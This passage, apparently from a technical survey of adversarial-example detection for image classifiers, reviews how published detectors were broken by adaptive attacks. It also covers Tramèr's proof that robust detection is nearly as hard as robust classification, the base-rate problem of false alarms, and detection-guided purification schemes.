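| Limits the classifier to major components | Not reported | Less than for an ordinary convolutional network |
| Checks principal components of hidden layers | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Already failed |
| Two-sample test | Misses a batch of 100 attacked digits | Already failed |
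| Density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | 3.81 on MNIST, up from 2.05 |
| Dropout uncertainty | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 3.68 on MNIST, up from 2.05; 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurs the picture | Undoes 80% of barely successful attacks | No increase |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, mainly because their inventors had tested them on weaker attacks. The detector that reads hidden layers, for example, caught 99% of simple attacks.

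Some apparent signs of attack were quirks of MNIST. The minor principal components of its digits mostly describe pixels near the border, which are nearly always black in normal digits. The detector that used these components worked because attacks tend to brighten those pixels slightly, but an attacker can leave the border alone. Density failed on CIFAR-10 because the attacked picture had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases.

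On MNIST, where density did work, Carlini and Wagner first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until its density was above the median for normal digits. They needed only 100 random training pictures to estimate the density. An attacker with 5% of the training data, and none of the pictures the defender used, did equally well, so keeping the stored features secret would not have protected this detector.

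Dropout uncertainty did best overall. The first attack designed for it failed, with 60% of the adversarial examples still detected, because the uncertainty score gave gradient descent little to work with. The attack that succeeded ignored the score. It looked for a picture to which many random versions of the network all gave the same wrong label, which automatically makes the uncertainty low. It worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times as large a change as an attack on the unprotected network, though the change was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only detector they had not completely broken. (They also call its 3.68 the largest change needed on MNIST, although they report 3.81 for density.)

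The average change of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 is less than the 1.74 that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 permits, so it is not surprising that dropout uncertainty failed in Feng and colleagues' tests.

The two-sample test had failed to detect an attack even when given 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced this to a similarity measure that was too simple, the lack of any step to choose the measure that makes the test most sensitive, and the false assumption that attacked pictures are independent of one another. After they corrected all three problems, the test could tell attacked data from normal data, though it still gives one verdict for a whole batch.

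### Satisfying two conditions at once

Ma and colleagues published their local dimensionality detector after this test, and they did try a white-box attack on it. The attack failed on every MNIST digit and on at least 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Yet Athalye and colleagues got past the detector by making high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% with perturbations of about 8/255. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) also found the score ineffective against adversarial pictures made on a different network. Ma and colleagues had presented the detector as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a complete defence.

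A failed white-box attack is weak evidence that a detector works, because the attacker has to get both a wrong label and a low suspicion score at once. The usual method adds the two losses together with a weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too large, the attack may produce an image that the detector accepts but the classifier still labels correctly. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this "perturbation waste". They avoid it by taking steps against the classifier until the label is wrong, then against the detector while it stays wrong.

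Each step could undo the previous one, so they also remove the part of it that affects the other condition. If $a$ is the gradient for the current condition and $b$ the gradient for the other, the attack moves along

$$a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}\, b.$$

For example, $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = (0, 2)$ give $(3, 0)$. Small steps in this direction make progress on the first condition and hardly change the second.

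They used this attack on four detectors from 2019 to 2021 that nobody had yet broken. Accuracy fell to 0% on all four, with an AUC below 50%, so the attacked pictures looked more normal to the detectors than the normal ones. One of the four plants hidden patterns in the classifier during training, so that gradient attacks drift towards them and can be detected. Its inventors had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded. The new attack succeeded every time at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 93% of the time even with the detector set to reject half of all normal pictures. Attacking the CIFAR-10 detectors took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

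One response is to train the detector on attacks aimed at it, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes. This applies adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier, so it loses some of the convenience of a test-time defence.

Other recent work looks for better scores. *USAD* (2026) continues the statistical approach, while *GradID* (2025) examines the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It hypothesizes that the gradients for a set of attacked inputs vary in fewer directions than those for normal inputs. An attack on this score has to compute how a change in the picture changes that gradient, which requires the gradient of a gradient. Leaving out a similar term made MimicDiffusion and CLIPure look robust, so a convincing test of *GradID* has to include this second gradient.

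Diffusion models provide another score, which measures how much a picture changes when the model reconstructs it. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested three reconstruction-based detectors on a related task, telling AI-generated pictures from photographs. Each was tested on pictures from four image generators. The detectors were reliable on unaltered pictures, but 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced their accuracy to nearly 0%. Although the task is different, the result shows that a gradient-based attack can manipulate a reconstruction-based score as easily as a classifier's output.

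### Turning a detector into a classifier

If computing time doesn't matter, detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying attacked inputs correctly, though it looks like a weaker goal. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to perturbations up to a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations up to half that size.

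Consider a classifier that can also reject. Call it robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts $x$ with the right label, and gives every other input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ either the right label or a rejection. The first requirement excludes the trivial detector that rejects everything. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that always tries to give a label:

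1. Run the detector on the received input $x'$. If it accepts, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that label.
3. If there is none, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. To see why, suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $x'$. If the detector accepts $x'$, its label is right, because $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $x'$, the search in step 2 can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the detector accepts it. The search may return some other accepted point $z$, but then

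$$d(x,z) \le d(x,x') + d(x',z) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

and within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ the detector accepts nothing with a wrong label. So $z$ has the right label too.

Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255 and the attacker raises one pixel value from 100 to 104. The search covers values from 100 to 108, all within 8 of the original. The same is true of every other pixel value. So if the detector is robust on 90% of pictures at 8/255, the new classifier is robust on at least 90% at 4/255.

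Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword.

Step 2 is difficult because the search region is too large to check exhaustively. At a radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to nine values, so the region contains up to about $10^{2931}$ pictures. A gradient search may find an accepted picture, but because neural networks are not convex functions, it may also get stuck, and the classifier then has to guess.

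The proof still matters because the new classifier needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that lack of data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power, and that nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust by using extra computing power at prediction time. Purifiers are one attempt to do this, but in careful re-tests DiffPure was much less robust than adversarially trained models. A claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255.

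### What published detectors would imply

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many papers report only error rates, so he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting the classifier's ordinary error rate, the share of missed attacks and the share of false alarms from 100%. The same picture can count towards more than one of these rates, so the estimate tends to understate the claims. He compared the result with the best robust classifier at half the budget. The table shows three of the detectors described above and one from 2021.

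| Detector | Budget | Robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Local dimensionality | MNIST, $\ell_2$ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| A detector from 2021 | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 4.0 | 56% | 10% |

Of the 14, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and none of the papers mentioned this. Most papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector, so their figures did not measure the worst case. The detector in the last row was tested against adaptive attacks, but these were apparently weak. On MNIST, its inventors claimed robustness to an $\ell_2$ change of 8.9. This is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker allowed that much change could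 turn a 4 into a real 9.

Adversarial training has improved since then, so the comparison should use newer figures. A detector with more than about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 would now imply a classifier with record robust accuracy.

The proof also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, the defender can build a detector that rejects any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of a point the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacked input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ passed this check with a wrong label. The point halfway between it and $x$ would then have the same wrong label. But that point lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the robust classifier makes no mistakes, so no such input can pass. The detector also rejects many normal inputs, because it accepts a clean input only if the classifier gives the same label to every point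 within $\varepsilon/2$ of it.

Certified results closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

Good detectors may still be possible. People classify slightly altered pictures correctly, so robust classifiers, and therefore robust detectors, can presumably exist. The theorem also doesn't cover every kind of attack, because it requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not. The theorem also concerns the worst input within the budget. A detector that fails on that input may still be worth having if it catches 95% of the attacks in circulation, as long as attackers don't know about it.

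### False alarms when attacks are rare

False alarms can make a detector useless even if it catches most attacks. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, 100 of them attacked, and its detector catches 95% of the attacked inputs but also flags 5% of the normal ones. It would reject 95 attacked inputs and 49,995 normal ones, so only about 0.2% of the rejected inputs would be attacked.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
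|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Published tests commonly use a 5% false-alarm rate, according to Bryniarski and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, but with attacks this rare, more than 99% of the alarms would still be false. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half of the alarms would be correct, but a rate that low is hard to measure. A detector with that rate would raise only about one false alarm on the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. A detector that raised none could still have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 0.03%.

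Alarms are more reliable when attacks come in clusters. If half of the inputs from one account are attacked, 95% of the alarms for that account are right, even at a 5% false-alarm rate. This is one reason to look at sequences of queries instead of single inputs. A black-box attacker who learns from the system's answers usually has to submit many slightly different versions of the same picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing a compact encoding of each past query and raising an alarm when a new query is too close to several earlier ones. The defender has to keep this history for as long as an attack might last, and attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. Later versions stopped standard black-box attacks almost completely. But Ryan Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning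 Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, used the system's rejections to learn how different queries had to be to avoid detection. Adjusting the queries accordingly raised the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several data sets. A white-box attacker doesn't need repeated queries, because the search can run on a private copy of the classifier.

### Cleaning only the suspicious inputs

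A false alarm does less harm if it leads to extra processing instead of a rejection. Strong purification takes time and lowers clean accuracy, so a defender may want to use it only on suspicious inputs. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 19 out of 20 normal inputs would then reach the classifier unchanged.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, detect attacks on a classifier that separates real speech from computer-generated imitations. The defence lightly cleans each recording with a diffusion model and measures how much the classifier's score changes. The score tends to change much more for an attacked recording than for a normal one. If the change exceeds a threshold, the defence cleans the original recording more strongly before classifying it. Otherwise, it classifies the original recording without cleaning.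 Setting the threshold requires only normal recordings, not examples of attacks. The diffusion model was trained on both real and fake speech so that cleaning would be less likely to erase the traces that reveal a fake.

Kayhan and Yan report that this defence beat nine others on three classifiers and remained effective against an attacker who knew about it. But attackers can exploit the skipped strong cleaning by looking for a recording that fools the classifier and whose score hardly changes under light cleaning. This is easier than fooling a system that cleans everything strongly. As with DiffPure, independent researchers need to test this defence with exact gradients.

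*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme for brain scans. A separate network hides parts of each scan and reconstructs them. The larger the reconstruction error, the more suspicious the scan and the more purification steps it gets. Accuracy under attack rose from 49.50% to 87.33%, and accuracy on clean scans was 97.67%. However, the attack formula uses only the classifier's gradient, so the 87.33% probably measures accuracy against an attacker who ignores both the detector and the purifier. The initial 49.50% is also high for a task with two labels (tumour or no tumour). An attack that always worked would bring accuracy to zero, so either the classifier was already fairly robust or the attack was weak.
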